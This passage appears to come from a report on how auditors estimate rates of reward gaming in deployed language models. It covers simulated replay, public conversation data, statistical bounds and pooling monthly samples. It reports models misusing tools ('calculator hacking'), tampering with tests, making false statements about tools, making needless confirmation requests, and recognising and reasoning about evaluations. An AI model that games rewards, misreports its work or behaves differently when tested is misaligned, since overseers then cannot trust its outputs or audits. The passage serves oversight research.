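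The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT, a difference they say they have since removed. Calculator hacking may be especially sensitive to such differences because it consists of misusing the browser tool.

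A company can check for this fault before a release by replaying the outgoing model on that model's recent conversations. The model's true production rates are already known, so any large difference between those and the simulated rates must come from the simulation. An environment that passes this check could still be wrong for the new model, which may use the tools differently.

An agent's environment is harder to reproduce because a run may involve hundreds of tool calls, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the audit is meant to prevent. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A GPT-5.4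 judge then tried to pick the real continuation of each session over a simulated one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the simulator lacked these aids. The rates of misbehaviour in simulated and real sessions were also similar. This is encouraging for audits of coding agents, although the judge's failure to notice a difference doesn't prove that a rare behaviour would occur at the same rate in both.

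### Public conversations for outside auditors

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the simulation with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. Volunteers shared these chats in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Forecasts based on WildChat were worse but still informative. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent production conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models had the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error in the misalignment categories from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

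Sheahan and Carroll tested WildChat on five models, adding o3 and GPT-5, and found that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the production rate. A forecast of 1 in 5,000 is therefore compatible with a production rate from about 1 in 460 to 1 in 55,000. They also found calculator hacking in GPT-5.1's replies to WildChat conversations, at a rate similar to its real rate. The old conversations could not have contained that behaviour, so a replay can reveal gaming that is new to the model under test.

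WildChat is weakest where reward gaming is most likely to matter. Errors in the six categories most closely connected with tools and longer tasks were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An auditor would learn almost nothing from these conversations about how often a coding agent tampers with its tests. Williams and colleagues also say that WildChat may suit OpenAI's models better than other companies' because it consists of older ChatGPT traffic.

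### Models that recognise tests

A sample can have the right mix of tasks and still misrepresent deployment if the model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model classified each record as coming from a test or from real use. Monitors searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an evaluation, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how its work would be overseen or judged.

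| Source of the records | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning states that it is a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Reward-hacking evaluations | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |

Some of the reward-hacking evaluations were coding problems with no honest solution. The copy of GPT-5.2 classified every record from them as a test, often because of obvious cues such as an exam-style question or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The simulated conversations were about as hard to recognise as real ones. It classified 5% of production conversations as tests, and many of those did come from users trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

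A model that can recognise a test when asked may not notice one during the work, or may notice it without changing its behaviour. The metagaming figures are more worrying for an auditor. A monitor rated how much metagaming reasoning affected the model's decisions on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 72.7 in the reward-hacking evaluations and 0.08 in production. These ratings don't show whether the tests make gaming more or less common. A model might behave better because it expects scrutiny, or it might game more because it treats an artificial problem as a puzzle in which any trick is fair.

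If the model hides its gaming whenever it recognises a test, the effect on a clean sample is the same as that of a reviewer with low recall. Let s be the share of tests that the model takes for real work. Only those outputs can reveal gaming, so the bound becomes

p ≈ 3/(ns)

If the model recognises 99% of the tests, only 30 of 3,000 clean outputs come from tests it didn't recognise, and the bound is 10% instead of 0.1%. If it recognises all of them, there is no bound. Kaur makes a similar point about a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. All the outputs then depend on that one decision, so more tests of the same kind reveal little about how the model behaves elsewhere.

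### After a model update or a change in usage

A clean sample from one version of a model gives no upper bound on the rate of gaming in the next version. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, false statements about tools became three times as common, while needless requests for confirmation fell from 45.0 to 17.6 per 100,000 replies. An auditor can replay the old prompts through the new version and review those outputs. If all 3,000 reviewed outputs are clean, the 0.1% bound applies to the new version on the old mix of prompts, as long as the replay environment matches the product.

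If the model stays the same but its users change, an auditor can still use the old sample by reweighting it to the new mix of tasks, provided the gaming rate on each type of task hasn't changed. Suppose coding was 10% of traffic and supplied 300 of the 3,000 clean outputs, and it then grows to 50% of traffic. The new bound has to allow for gaming that occurs only in coding, where the sample has just 300 outputs. The bound on the gaming rate in coding is 3/300, or 1%, and coding is now half of traffic, so the bound on the overall rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%.

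Reweighting can't help with kinds of use that were absent from the old sample. If a new tool accounts for 5% of next month's outputs, the clean sample is compatible with gaming in all of that tool's outputs. The upper bound for all traffic is then 0.1% of the familiar 95% plus all of the new 5%, or about 5.1%. Reviewing even a few hundred outputs from the new tool would lower this bound much more than reviewing thousands more from the old traffic. According to Williams and colleagues, past conversations can become unrepresentative because of new applications, tools and connections to outside services, as well as world events, seasons and changes in privacy settings that alter which data a company can use.

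Such changes may also help explain why rates often varied more within one model's deployment than between models, although the largest changes came with new models. Williams and colleagues sampled conversations from long periods to get broad coverage, but later concluded that using only the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### Pooling monthly samples

An auditor who can review only 250 outputs a month may want to combine a year of clean samples into one sample of 3,000. Whether this is legitimate depends on the claim. If pₜ is the gaming rate in month t, the probability that all twelve samples are clean is approximately

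e^(−250 · (p₁ + p₂ + … + p₁₂)) = e^(−3,000 · average rate)

The pooled sample therefore supports a 95% bound of 0.1% on the average of the twelve monthly rates, even if the rate changed during the year. To bound the share of the year's outputs that were gamed, the auditor should sample each month in proportion to its traffic, or busy months will be underweighted.

The bound on the year's average rate constrains the latest month's rate much less tightly. If gaming began in December, only that month's 250 outputs could reveal it. If they show none, the bound on December's rate is 3/250, or 1.2%. A December rate of 1.2% would make the year's average 0.1%, which is still within the bound from the pooled sample.

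Pooling twelve clean monthly samples supports a 0.1% bound on the current rate only if the rate has been constant, and the monthly counts can't establish that. At a rate of 1 in 5,000, a monthly sample contains 0.05 gamed outputs on average. If the rate then rose twentyfold, the next sample would contain one on average, but would still have a 37% chance of containing none.

The auditor has to justify pooling with records of what changed. The auditor can combine months for a claim about the present if the company used the same model version, system prompt, tools and safety filters throughout, and the sampling method also stayed the same. After a change to any of these, the auditor should start a new pool or limit the claim to the past average.

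Changes in usage are easier to detect than changes in gaming, because the auditor can count common features in the whole log automatically. In a monthly log of a million outputs, a rise in the flagged share from 1.0% to 1.1% would be about ten standard errors, far too large to be chance. If the flagged share shifts like that, or the mix of tasks changes, the auditor has a reason to stop pooling until someone has explained the change. A steady flagged share is weaker evidence that gaming hasn't changed, since a new kind of gaming may leave the suspicion score unchanged.
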